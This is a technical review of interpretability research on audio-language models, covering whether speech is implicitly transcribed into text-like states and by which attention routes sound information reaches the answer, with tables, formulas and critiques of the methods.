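On 282 short synthetic prompts such as "The capital of France is", Recall@10 for the spoken words was about 62% with the logit lens, 69% with the latent lens and over 80% with a linear probe. The control reached about 15% with the latent lens and 9% with the probe. Despite its high score, the probe gives the weakest evidence that speech states are text-like, because it was trained on five million labeled positions and can use any linear trace of a word, including a purely acoustic one. The two lenses give stronger evidence because they compare speech states with the model's own representations of written words.

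The result also holds for natural speech. On 2,100 utterances from seven collections, the logit lens recovered 71.7% of words and the probe 89.4%, while the latent lens fell to 40.3%. The models were trained on data from five of the seven collections, which might have helped. But the latent lens did best on the other two, so familiarity with the recordings probably doesn't explain the result.

The text phase spans layers 2 to 25 but is not continuous across them. When Sternberg and colleagues applied the logit lens only to the last position of each word, they recovered 33.9% of words, compared with 9.2% at the first position. The typical word covers six tokens, and its written form usually appears at only one or two of them. Of the words that were recoverable at all, 37.7% stayed in the top ten for at least five consecutive layers and 17.3% for at least ten.

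The low score at the first position makes sense, because the model hasn't yet received the whole word. In some examples, the decoded word changes as more sound arrives. "White" first decodes as "why", "kingdom" as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack". "Lime" ends up decoded as "line", which is the kind of mistake a speech recognizer makes.

The same states also contain predictions of what comes next. The logit lens revealed the next word of the sentence in 23.9% of cases, and the unspoken answer at the end of the prompt in 41.6%. For example, "London" becomes readable after "The capital of the United Kingdom is". Sternberg and colleagues looked for a fixed order, with transcription before prediction, but didn't find one.

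*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar guesses in PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time. While a user asks about the pros and cons of renewable energy, the middle layers decode to "pros" after "their" and to "cons" after "and". The last layers don't follow the user, because they produce the model's own output, which at that moment is mostly silence.

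### What training produces implicit transcription

To find the source of the effect, Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. "Interleaved" data consist of sentences that switch between speech and text.

| Starting point | Training data | Recall@10 for the spoken word |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained text model | One third interleaved (official SIMS model) | 61.9% |
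| Pretrained text model | One third interleaved (their own version) | 48.8% |
| Pretrained text model | Two thirds interleaved | 49.1% |
| Pretrained text model | Five sixths interleaved | 2.7% |
| Pretrained text model | Speech and text, none interleaved | 3.8% |
| Pretrained text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | Speech and text, none interleaved | 5.8% |
| Random weights | One third interleaved | 2.2% |

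The effect needs both a pretrained text model and training data that interleaves speech and text. A plausible reason is that when a sentence switches from speech to text halfway, the model must predict a written word from spoken ones. A model that already predicts text well can do this most easily by mapping the speech onto the states that the written words would have produced. A model that starts from random weights has no such states to map onto.

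The fall from 49% to 3% at five sixths interleaved is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much interleaving leaves the model with too little pure speech and pure text. The two models with one third interleaved differ by 13 points despite sharing a recipe, so small differences in the table mean little, but this fall is much larger. However, the team scored these versions only with the logit lens, and a probe might still find a word that no longer lines up with the output matrix.

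Sternberg and colleagues also asked whether models with more implicit transcription know more when the question is spoken. For each of the 282 prompts, they compared the likelihood of the true ending with that of a wrong one, such as a yellow banana against a red one. Across the model versions, the rank correlation between this score and Recall@10 was 0.70 for the spoken word and 0.65 for the next word, both statistically significant. They present the result as an association. Pretraining on text gives a model both facts and text-like internal states, so the two measures would rise together even if the hidden words played no part in retrieving the facts. A causal test would strengthen or weaken the transcription inside a single model and measure how its answers change.

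### Does an audio-augmented model behave like a transcriber plus a text model?

An audio-augmented model doesn't need to learn speech units, and its encoder often comes from a speech recognizer. It is therefore natural to compare it with a *cascade*, in which a recognizer transcribes the speech and a text model answers from the transcript. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Jayadev Billa argues that if the transcript contains everything a task needs, a speech model and a cascade built on the same language model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. He built cascades by pairing the recognizer Whisper with Llama-3.1-8B to match Ultravox, and with Qwen2-7B to match Qwen2-Audio.

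He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two systems agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they sort news stories into four equally common topics and agree on 95% of them, kappa is (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.93. Billa found the same value for Ultravox and its matched cascade on news topics. Their kappa was 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on the sentiment of film reviews. For Qwen2-Audio, kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks. For comparison, two cascades that differed only in recognizer size had kappas of 0.93 to 0.98.

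Ultravox and its cascade also make similar errors. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time, compared with one in three by chance. In one commonsense question, both mistook "mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York City instead of Toronto. But in 81% of the shared news errors, the recognizer had transcribed the story correctly, so those errors come from how Llama classifies business and technology news. The agreement therefore shows that the two systems share a language model and that the words were enough for the task, but not that Ultravox ever represented the words as text.

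Billa looked for more direct evidence inside the models by applying the logit lens at each layer and measuring what fraction of the decoded tokens appeared anywhere in the true transcript. In Ultravox the fraction is practically zero up to layer 12, then rises to 8% at layer 20, 17% at layer 28 and 34% at layer 31, the final layer. In Qwen2-Audio it peaks at 23% at layer 28. Text thus emerges much later than in SIMS-Llama3.2-3B and doesn't fade at the end, as expected of models that output text instead of speech units.

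These percentages should be read with some caution. Billa didn't report a matched-frequency control, so a decoded "the" counts as a success in almost any sentence. He read audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio, so the two curves are hard to compare. The last layer normally predicts the next token, so some matches at layer 31 may be guesses about upcoming words.

### How much of the voice survives

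Billa also trained linear probes for loudness (energy), pitch and spelling. The spelling probe assigns a character or a blank to each audio position, and its score is one minus the character error rate. The energy and pitch scores are the share of variance each probe explains.

| Model | Layer | Energy | Pitch | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
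| Qwen2-Audio | 31 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Ultravox | 0 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Ultravox | 16 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Ultravox | 31 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The score for energy hardly declines with depth in either model. The score for pitch falls by about a quarter in Qwen2-Audio and a sixth in Ultravox, where it was already low when the sound entered the language model. Billa interprets this as a gradual loss of acoustic detail while text forms. That fits Ultravox, where spelling becomes easier to read as pitch becomes harder to read. In Qwen2-Audio, both become harder to read in the last layers.

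The spelling scores suggest that the models transcribe in different places. In Qwen2-Audio, the states are half legible at layer 0, so much of the transcription must have happened in the encoder. In Ultravox, almost all of it happens inside the language model. Billa attributes the difference to cross-attention in Qwen2-Audio, where the language model receives the encoder's output through separate connections. But *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists a single linear projection between Qwen2-Audio's encoder and its language model, so the difference probably needs another explanation.

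Billa then tested whether the emerging text is enough to perform tasks. He decoded the layer-31 states of Ultravox with the logit lens and gave the resulting words to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (kappa 0.94), although only about a third of the decoded tokens belonged to the transcript, because a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. Agreement was much lower on sentiment (0.14) and commonsense questions (0.25), where the copy's accuracy was 51% and 33%, against 84% and 67% for Ultravox. Ultravox must have access to information that the logit lens cannot recover, which could be a better transcript in a form the lens misses or something else.

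### Erasing the text

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes a chosen concept from hidden states, so that one can see what the model does without it. Let $h$ be a hidden state and $z$ a label, such as which word the speaker said. LEACE makes the smallest change to the states, in the least-squares sense, that leaves no covariance between $h$ and $z$. After that, no linear classifier can predict $z$ from $h$ better than a constant guess. In the version Billa used, the edited state is

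$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W h$$

where $W$ rescales the states so that all directions vary equally, $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with $z$ after the rescaling, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

In the toy state (0.2, 1.4, 3) from the logit-lens example, the third number stands for pitch. If that number varies independently of the others, erasing pitch gives (0.2, 1.4, 0) and the model's top word is still "train". If the second number tends to rise with pitch, LEACE has to change it too, which removes some information about the word.

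For the main test, Billa used the first word of each utterance as the concept to erase, which meant removing 159 of about 4,000 dimensions. Removing that many might hurt any model, whatever they contain, so he also erased 159 random dimensions as a control. Another condition erased pitch and energy, which takes only two dimensions. He applied each eraser at nine layers at once. The figures are accuracy in percent.

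| Model and erasure | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, none | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 |
| Ultravox, text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Ultravox, random | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 |
| Ultravox, pitch and energy | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio, none | 80.6 | 83.0 | 63.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio, text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio, random | 74.0 | 79.5 | 51.0 | 19.1 |
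| Qwen2-Audio, pitch and energy | 75.1 | 79.1 | 57.1 | 25.5 |

Billa concludes that both models need their internal text. The random control shows that removing just any 159 dimensions doesn't cause the collapse. But a model that could no longer tell what the speaker said should still get about half of the sentiment questions right by guessing between two labels, so an accuracy of 0% means that it stopped giving valid answers.

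This is probably because the erasers stayed on while the model wrote its answer, so erasing the directions that distinguish words would damage the writing as well as any hidden transcript. Two further runs could separate these effects. One would erase only at audio positions, and the other would apply the same erasers to the text model with a typed transcript. A fairer random control would remove dimensions that the model uses as heavily as those it uses for words.

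The remaining rows are hard to interpret too. Erasing two acoustic dimensions lowered Ultravox's scores on sentiment and commonsense more than erasing 159 random ones did, although neither task depends on the voice. In Qwen2-Audio, the acoustic eraser also made the spelling harder to read, so it removed text information along with pitch. On emotion, the random control alone halved the accuracy of both models, and Billa advises caution with those figures.

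Even when a model's internal states for speech and text look similar, the model may not use them in the same way. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports that speech and text states point in increasingly similar directions in deeper layers while the distance between them grows. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compares four speech models on spoken and written versions of the same questions, and all four do worse on the spoken ones in both benchmarks. If the models formed a complete internal transcript and used it as they use text, most of that difference in performance should have disappeared.

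### Encoder-free models

Qwen2-Audio's encoder does part of the transcription before the language model starts. An encoder-free model has to do all of it in its own layers, where researchers can follow the steps.

Harwath and colleagues measured how closely each layer of Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small matches several descriptions of the same speech. Gemma takes in raw audio samples, but by layer 3 its states match a spectrogram with a similarity of 0.95. The match with speech sounds peaks at layer 8 in Gemma and layer 7 in Inkling-Small, and the match with word identity peaks at layer 9 in both. The match with words then drops quickly, while the match with the meaning of the whole sentence starts to rise at layer 10 and stays high. Separate speech encoders such as HuBERT and WavLM go through the same early stages.

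So word identity stands out in these models for only a few layers before sentence meaning takes over. This looks like a short version of the text phase in SIMS-Llama3.2-3B, but the comparison used word labels, not the model's own text tokens, so a state that distinguishes "train" from "rain" by sound alone would also score well.

The early layers can also be used as an encoder. Harwath and colleagues froze the first 12 layers of Gemma and trained small classifiers on them. Emotion recognition reached 66.8%, about the same as HuBERT Large at 67.6%, but speech recognition made errors on 9.6% of words, compared with 3.6% for HuBERT Large. The layers do well at summarizing a clip but less well at representing it sound by sound. A separate audio-only network trained to imitate them kept most of their performance with 200 million parameters, about 7% of the 2.73 billion in those 12 layers.

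Gemma's early layers do an encoder's work for images as well as speech. Its representations of 797 photographs stayed nearly identical up to layer 12 whether the preceding text was blank, the correct caption or captions from other pictures. When used as an image encoder, layer 10 averaged 58.4% over ten tasks, against 73.6% for the dedicated encoder SigLIP2. It came close to SigLIP2 on satellite images (83.2% against 86.4%) but fell far behind on pet breeds (53.7% against 92.9%). Unlike with images, one can name the stages that speech passes through on the way to words.

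### Do pictures have a transcript?

Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, rendered passages as images and asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions about them. With letters 15 pixels high, the model could copy out the answer for 84% of the questions. On those questions, it scored 66.4% when working from its own transcript but only 55.7% when working from the image. A model that can transcribe a page therefore doesn't necessarily use the words when it answers directly from the image.

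The logit lens decodes the printed words only from layer 24 of 36 onward, and the readout reaches half its peak at layer 30. Shi also cut the connections from the question and answer to the image layer by layer, and found that the answer draws on the image mainly between layers 14 and 30. By this estimate, 81% of the image's contribution to the answer comes before the printed words become readable. The answer in this model therefore seems to depend mostly on states that the lens can't yet read as words.

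Measured this way, speech in Ultravox and printed text in Qwen3-VL-8B look rather similar, with words emerging about two thirds of the way through the layers. SIMS-Llama3.2-3B is the exception, with an early text phase that depends on interleaved training. The depth also varies among vision-language models. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) covers five models and reports that the layers where printed text starts to affect the output depend on how a model combines vision with language.

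When a lens can read words only in late layers, the lens itself may also be the reason, as it was for objects in photographs. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, placed random English words on photographs and looked for the attention heads (the parallel units that carry out the attention step) that supply the printed word when the model transcribes it. Replacing the output of the top 10% of heads with an average removed the model's ability to transcribe. Forcing these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing made the model write "feathers".

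They then combined the heads into a single matrix and applied it to image states before the logit lens:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(L h)\big), \qquad L = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O W_V$$

where $W_V$ is what a head reads from a state and $W_O$ is what it writes back. With this step, printed words and object names are readable from layer 0. This fits the latent-lens results of Krojer and colleagues on photographs.

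The matrix $L$ shows what the later heads *would* write if they attended to a given image token. A state from which a head can produce "feathers" is different from the word itself, and Shi's results suggest that the difference matters for answering questions. The same distinction applies to speech. A lens built from the heads that transcribe in Ultravox might well decode words long before layer 20, but testing whether the model uses them would still be necessary.

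Feucht and colleagues did run such a test for images. When they edited the directions that these heads read, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod resting on a green plant stem. Later layers can thus turn part of the model's representation of a photograph into words. But a bird's wing could equally be "feathers", "wing" or "brown", and a photograph, unlike a transcript, has no ordered sequence of words for the model to recover.

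### Tone of voice and other sounds

If a model reduced speech to a transcript, it would lose the tone of voice. Koduru and colleagues tested this with recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They averaged the hidden states over each clip, trained a probe to classify the style, and tested it on new speakers. In Qwen2-Audio, the probe was right 78–80% of the time at every layer of the language model, compared with 14% by guessing. But when they asked the model to describe the tone, its answers matched the style only 19.7% of the time. For "Go to hell!" it answered "angry" or "disgusted" in six of the seven styles.

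To measure this, they compared how much a model's answers depend on the words and how much on the style:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\text{answer}, \text{words})}{\mathrm{NMI}(\text{answer}, \text{words}) + \mathrm{NMI}(\text{answer}, \text{style})}$$

Normalized mutual information (NMI) is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. A model that judged tone entirely from the words would score 1. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.977 and Qwen2.5-Omni 0.272. NMI is biased toward 1 here because there are many more sentences than styles, but the gap between the two models remained after Koduru and colleagues sorted the sentences into seven groups.

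So Qwen2-Audio answers like a transcriber, but it doesn't turn speech into text internally. Qwen2.5-Omni shows the reverse pattern. Its probe score falls from 81% to 74% through the language model, but it names the style correctly in 53.7% of cases, and in 94% of cases for whispering. Koduru and colleagues attribute this to its training to produce speech as well as text. They may be right, but the two models also differ in their projectors and, presumably, their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

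*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) found a similar gap in four audio-language models. It compared logit-lens scores at the answer position for words such as "question" and "statement", or "happy" and "sad", on recordings that differed only in delivery. The correct category was readable in late layers in eight of eleven model-task combinations. In seven of the eleven, the models' answers to the recordings were also less accurate than their answers to a transcript with a written cue naming the tone. Adding the direction for a category to the hidden state pushed the answers toward that category, whether or not it was correct. A model can thus hold both a hidden transcript and a good deal of information about the voice, and its answer may follow the transcript alone.

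The word "transcription" doesn't fit sounds other than speech. Fan and colleagues found that audio positions in Qwen3-Omni also decode to the names of sound sources and speakers' roles. A whip crack that decodes to "whip" contains no words to transcribe, so "whip" describes the sound as a caption describes a photograph. Billa tested only speech, so even if Ultravox does answer news questions by converting speech to text internally, his comparison gives no reason to expect the same for music or machinery.

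## When and by what route does sound reach the answer?

An audio-language model chooses the first word of its answer at the last position of the prompt, and anything it uses from the recording has to get there through attention. Finding "whip" in the hidden states at an audio position therefore doesn't explain how the model comes to write "a whip". For example, a recording might be followed by "What is the gender of the speaker? The speaker's gender is". On the *direct* route, the last position, "is", attends to the audio positions itself. On the *mediated* route, the word "gender" in the question attends to the audio in one layer and picks up information from the voice, and "is" attends to "gender" in a later layer. A model can use both routes, and how much it relies on each can depend on the task.

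Sound can reach the answer through the question tokens only if the question comes after the recording. Gemma 4 12B puts the text first, so causal attention prevents the question tokens from attending to the audio. The answer therefore has to draw on the audio tokens or the few marker tokens that follow them.

Attention weights can't establish which route a model uses, because a position may attend heavily to tokens that pass on little information. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) finds this in the late layers of audio-visual models. Studies of this question therefore cut connections or transplant hidden states.

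### Following an attribute through the layers

*AudioLens* examines the last position of the prompt. The team took 500 clips for each of four attributes from a benchmark called SAKURA: the speaker's gender (2 labels), the language spoken (8), the speaker's emotion (5) and the animal making a sound (9). They gave the clips to DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, whose language models all have 32 layers, and ended each prompt with a phrase such as "The speaker's gender is". At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at "is" and looked only at the probabilities of the possible labels. The *information score* of layer $\ell$ is

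$$I^{\ell} = \frac{\#\{\text{clips whose correct label is the most probable of the labels at layer } \ell\}}{\#\{\text{clips}\}}$$

At the last layer, this score is simply the model's accuracy. To summarize a whole curve in one number, the team computed a *critical layer*, the average layer number weighted by how far each layer's score exceeds a threshold slightly above guessing:

$$s^{\ell} = \max\!\Big(0,\; I^{\ell} - \frac{1+\alpha}{|Y|}\Big), \qquad \ell^{*} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} s^{\ell}\,\ell}{\sum_{\ell} s^{\ell}}$$

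Here $|Y|$ is the number of labels and $\alpha$ is 0.2. With five emotions, guessing scores 20% and the threshold is 24%. Suppose a toy model has six layers:

| Layer | Information score | Excess over 24% | Excess × layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 54% | 0.30 | 1.8 |

The excesses add up to 1.0 and the last column to 4.7, so the critical layer is 4.7. The toy model gets 54% of the clips right, although the lens reads the right label on 64% of them at layer 4. The real curves have similar dips, dropping sharply at some layers and recovering later.

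The critical layer comes later than the layer at which an attribute first becomes readable. If a model's score jumped to 100% at layer 16 of 32 and stayed there, its critical layer would be 24. The measured values, averaged over three prompt wordings, should be read with that in mind:

| Model | Gender | Language | Emotion | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | layer 23.9, 85.0% | layer 26.2, 91.5% | layer 28.8, 33.5% | layer 27.5, 18.7% |
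| Qwen-Audio | layer 25.6, 67.5% | layer 28.0, 88.7% | layer 30.9, 43.2% | layer 29.0, 68.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | layer 24.4, 86.2% | layer 28.6, 90.5% | layer 29.9, 64.4% | layer 28.2, 88.8% |

The percentages are accuracies. Gender comes first and emotion last in all three models. The late place of emotion fits Peng and Nuchged's results on two other models. On recordings of actors speaking matched sentences, they found that the answer position best separates four emotions at layer 25 of 28 in Audio Flamingo 3 and layer 32 of 32 in DeSTA2.5.

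*AudioLens* also reports that attributes with earlier critical layers tend to have higher accuracy. The correlation is −0.75 in DeSTA2. In the two Qwen models, it is significant only when the analysis leaves out gender, whose score declines in their last layers, and it is then −0.92 and −0.88. The paper suggests that an early result leaves more layers in which to refine it. The correlation may instead come from how the critical layer is defined. When a model is good at a task, its score probably clears the threshold in more layers, including early ones, and this alone lowers the weighted average. Each correlation also rests on only three or four attributes, measured with three wordings each.

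### Wrong answers

The information score generally rises with depth for clips that a model labels correctly, but for clips it gets wrong, the score peaks partway through the layers and then falls sharply. *AudioLens* concludes that some layers encode the attribute well and later layers degrade it.

Part of this pattern follows from sorting the clips by whether the model answered correctly. The last layer's score is the accuracy, so it has to be 0% for the clips the model got wrong and 100% for those it got right. Even a lens that ranked the emotions at random in the middle layers would put the correct one first on a fifth of the wrong clips, and the score would then have to fall to zero by the last layer. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the model lost information, and the case for that depends on how far the peak rises above chance.

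A stronger test is to give the information back. The team used 100 clips to find the layer $\bar\ell$ with the highest score among the wrong answers. On 400 other clips, they then added each clip's own state at that layer to its state five layers deeper, at the last position only:

$$h^{\bar\ell+5} \leftarrow h^{\bar\ell+5} + \lambda\, h^{\bar\ell}$$

With $\lambda = 1.25$, DeSTA2's accuracy at naming animals rose by 16.3% without training. The same edit with randomly chosen layers did clearly worse, which suggests that the information score picks out useful layers.

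The gain is relative, so it is smaller than it sounds. DeSTA2 averaged 18.7% on animals, where guessing gives 11%, so the improvement is probably about three percentage points, or a dozen of the 400 clips. The team also chose $\lambda$ from a sweep on those same clips. They tested only one of the twelve combinations of model and attribute, chosen because it was the hardest. The result does favor their account of what goes wrong, because the added state contains only what the model had already computed for that clip.

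Peng and Nuchged moved answers by much larger amounts when they added the direction for a category to the state at the answer position. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips that the model labeled "angry" rose from 36.6% to 100%, although this edit pushes every clip the same way, whatever its tone. They also replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a recording of the opposite category, and on the matched-sentence emotion recordings, all sixteen average shifts across four models went in the expected direction. So by the late layers, the state at the answer position carries the speaker's tone in a form that affects the output, but these experiments don't show how the tone got there.

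### Blocking the last word from the sound

In "The speaker's gender is", the word "gender" names what the model has to find out. If the mediated route supplied the answer, the state at "gender" should already contain it. *AudioLens* compares the information scores at "gender" and "is" and finds that "is" usually scores higher in the last few layers. On its own, this is weak evidence against the mediated route, because the late layers at "gender" are predicting the next word, "is", which doesn't require ranking "male" above "female".

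They therefore blocked attention from the last position to the audio but let all other positions attend to it, so the last position could still use what the question had absorbed from the recording. (DeSTA2 also receives a written transcript of the speech, so they blocked the last position's attention to that as well.) In most cases, the information scores and the accuracy dropped notably. They conclude that these models rely heavily on the direct route and that what the earlier text positions have absorbed isn't enough.

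If so, it could explain a weakness in reasoning. To answer "Can the animal in the recording climb trees?", a model has to identify a cat before it can use what it knows about cats, but nothing in the prompt cues it to name the animal. A model that collects an attribute mostly when the next word has to name it would have too little information about the animal's identity here. This explanation is plausible, but the *AudioLens* experiments don't include such questions.

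*Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) also examines the last prompt position. It measures the share of each head's attention from that position that goes to the audio, identifies heads that specialize in audio, and uses them to steer the model toward the sound.

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, used activation patching on the same prompts instead of blocking connections, with silence as the corrupted input. They copied activations only at text positions, so any recovery had to come from information that had already moved there from the audio. They tested DeSTA2, DeSTA2.5, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral on the same four attributes.

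Copying all text positions at one layer had quite different effects across models. In the two Qwen models, copying at early layers did almost nothing, and it restored the answer only from around layer 18 onward. In the DeSTA models, the effect grew gradually and leveled off after layer 15. Voxtral recovered earliest. The depth at which the text positions acquire information about the sound therefore depends on the model, even when the questions are worded identically.

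Chen and colleagues then copied the state at one position at a time. The last position restored the most in every model, and they call it an information bottleneck. Some of this is inevitable, because the output depends only on that position's state at the last layer, so copying it there must restore the answer completely. The smaller effect at the listed options, such as the animal names in "dog, cat, pig", is more informative. Copying the state there in the middle layers also restored part of the answer in the Qwen models, and did the same for language in DeSTA and Voxtral. The last position had only silence to attend to in the audio, so the information must have come through the option words. The mediated route therefore exists even in models that depend on direct reading.

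### Transcribing compared with answering questions

In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find that the balance between the routes depends on the task. They tested newer models (Audio-Flamingo-Next, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni). They divided each sequence into audio tokens, prompt tokens and generated answer tokens, then applied attention knockout separately to the connections from audio to prompt, audio to answer, and prompt to answer. Each knockout covered five consecutive layers. Sliding this window up one layer at a time gives a curve for each connection, with 44 points for a 48-layer model such as Qwen3-Omni.

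The transcription experiments used LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech, and measured the rise in word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the true transcript. Blocking the answer tokens from reading the audio generally raised the error rate most. In Step-Audio-R1, blocking them from reading the prompt also had a pronounced effect. Direct reading probably matters here because a transcript can run to dozens of words, each tied to a particular stretch of sound, and the short instruction to transcribe has few positions in which to store them beforehand.

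Zhang and colleagues tested question answering with multiple-choice questions from MMAU. Blocking the answer's direct attention to the audio had less effect than blocking the prompt's attention to the audio or the answer's attention to the prompt. Blocking the prompt's attention to the audio tended to hurt most in earlier layers, and blocking the answer's attention to the prompt often hurt most in later ones. Audio information must move in this order to reach the answer through the prompt. The sizes of the effects and the layers where they peak vary so much between models that Zhang and colleagues give no common layer range.

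They present the curves as evidence about the relative importance of the connections and don't claim that either task uses a single route.

### Two clips in one recording

Performance on the two tasks differs in another test from the same paper. Zhang and colleagues joined two recordings end to end, with no pause or marker between them, and asked three kinds of multiple-choice question: which two sounds occur, which came first, and in which half a given sound occurs. As a control, they asked the models to identify each clip by itself. They also joined pairs of LibriSpeech sentences and asked for a transcript. The figures are in percent, and the probe column, like the two before it, covers spoken command words.

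| Model | Commands, one clip | Commands, two clips | Best probe on prompt tokens | Word errors, one clip | Word errors, two clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 96.67 | 43.67 | 80.5 | 1.68 | 1.86 |
| MiMo-Audio | 94.67 | 40.67 | 84.0 | 3.19 | 4.49 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 97.67 | 56.00 | 86.8 | 2.21 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.00 | 88.67 | 77.8 | 1.43 | 1.53 |

Audio-Flamingo-Next falls from 96.67% to 43.67% on the commands, while its word error rate barely changes. It falls from 93.83% to 35.33% on music genres and from 97.67% to 54.33% on environmental sounds. Qwen3-Omni loses only 9 to 14 points on the three collections.

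Transcribing two joined sentences is the same task as transcribing one long sentence, but the questions require the model to notice that there are two clips, find the boundary and remember which sound was on which side. Even the control question differs from these, since it only requires the model to identify one clip. A closer comparison would have each model write down the two command words it hears. If Audio-Flamingo-Next wrote both correctly and still failed the questions, the fault would have to lie in how it uses the words.

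To find out whether the information had been lost, Zhang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the prompt tokens and trained two linear probes at each layer, one for the first clip and one for the second. At the best layer, the two probes averaged 80.5% accuracy on commands and 90.1% on music in Audio-Flamingo-Next, compared with 43.67% and 35.33% for the model itself. So the prompt tokens absorb the identity of both clips, but the model fails to use it.

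The gap between probe scores and answer accuracy is real but somewhat exaggerated. The 80.5% probe score is for a single clip, but a question about order requires identifying both clips. If errors on the two clips are independent, the probe is right on both only about 65% of the time. Qwen3-Omni had the lowest probe score of the four models on the command clips but answered 88.67% of the questions about them correctly, so differences in probe scores don't explain which models answer well.

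None of this shows that the failures come from the mediated route breaking down. Knockout needs questions that a model normally gets right, so Zhang and colleagues ran it on MMAU rather than on the joined clips that caused the failures, as they point out.

### Do the two studies conflict?

*AudioLens* finds direct reading on questions about a sound, while Zhang and colleagues find mediation. Several differences between the studies, including a difference in definitions, could explain this.

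The model chooses the first token of its answer at the last position of the prompt. *AudioLens* blocks that position from the audio and treats the result as evidence of direct reading. Zhang and colleagues define answer tokens as those that the model generates. Read literally, their definition counts attention from the last prompt position to the audio as audio-to-prompt transfer, so blocking it appears to disrupt the mediated route. In a transcript, the model chooses only the first token at this position and the rest at generated positions. In a multiple-choice answer, the first token may determine the whole answer. The definition alone could therefore make transcription look direct and question answering look mediated.

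This can't be the full explanation, because blocking the generated answer's access to the prompt lowered accuracy on MMAU. If the models had answered with a single letter chosen at the last prompt position, the block would have come too late to change the answer. Either the answers were several tokens long, or the team counted the last prompt position as part of the answer, in which case the objection no longer applies.

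The prompt-to-answer block also hides the question and the options from the answer, along with anything they have absorbed from the sound. A model that can't attend to the options should do badly whatever route the sound takes. The damage from blocking audio to prompt is therefore better evidence for mediation in this study, because that block leaves the written question intact. The patching of option words by Chen and colleagues avoids the problem because it changes what those positions have absorbed but keeps the words the same.

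The blocks also cover different numbers of layers. For the last position to depend only on the other text positions, as *AudioLens* describes, its mask has to cover every layer. A five-layer window leaves the other layers unblocked. If the answer position read the same information from the audio at layers 12, 20 and 28, a five-layer window could remove at most one of the three readings. Such redundancy could explain the small direct effect on question answering, though the same argument applies to the audio-to-prompt connection, where the windows did more damage.

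The prompts also favor different routes. "The speaker's gender is" needs only one more word, which the answer position can read from the voice without much help. An MMAU question can be long and specific, and full answer options follow it, so its tokens have more information to extract from the sound and more positions in which to store it.

Model generation matters too, but its effect is untested, and no model appears in both studies. Chen and colleagues show that models of similar age can differ widely in when their text positions absorb the sound. Fan and colleagues patched the audio positions in Qwen3-Omni, which tests whether the states there can restore an answer but not the route they take to it.

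Both routes probably operate in all these models. Naming a simple attribute seems to depend heavily on the answer position's own access to the audio, while answers to longer questions seem to draw more on what the question tokens have absorbed. An experiment could test this in one model with two masks over all layers. One mask would cut off only the last prompt position from the audio, and the other would cut off every prompt position except the last. Running both on the short attribute prompts and on MMAU would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the definitions.

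### Tone and speaker cues across the layers

The timing described so far is for text positions. At the audio positions, cues in the voice may fade after the early layers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, studied Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, whose language models both have 28 layers, numbered from 0. They averaged the hidden states over the audio positions at each layer and trained linear probes to tell a child's voice from an adult's, a man's from a woman's, and one emotion from another. In both models, the probes did well in layers 0 to 6, noticeably worse at layer 7, and little better than guessing by the end.

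When probes tested for the meaning of spoken commands, such as requests to turn a light on or off, accuracy was low up to layer 6, jumped at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. Yang and colleagues infer that layers 0 to 6 carry voice cues, layers 7 to 14 carry meaning, and later layers prepare the output.

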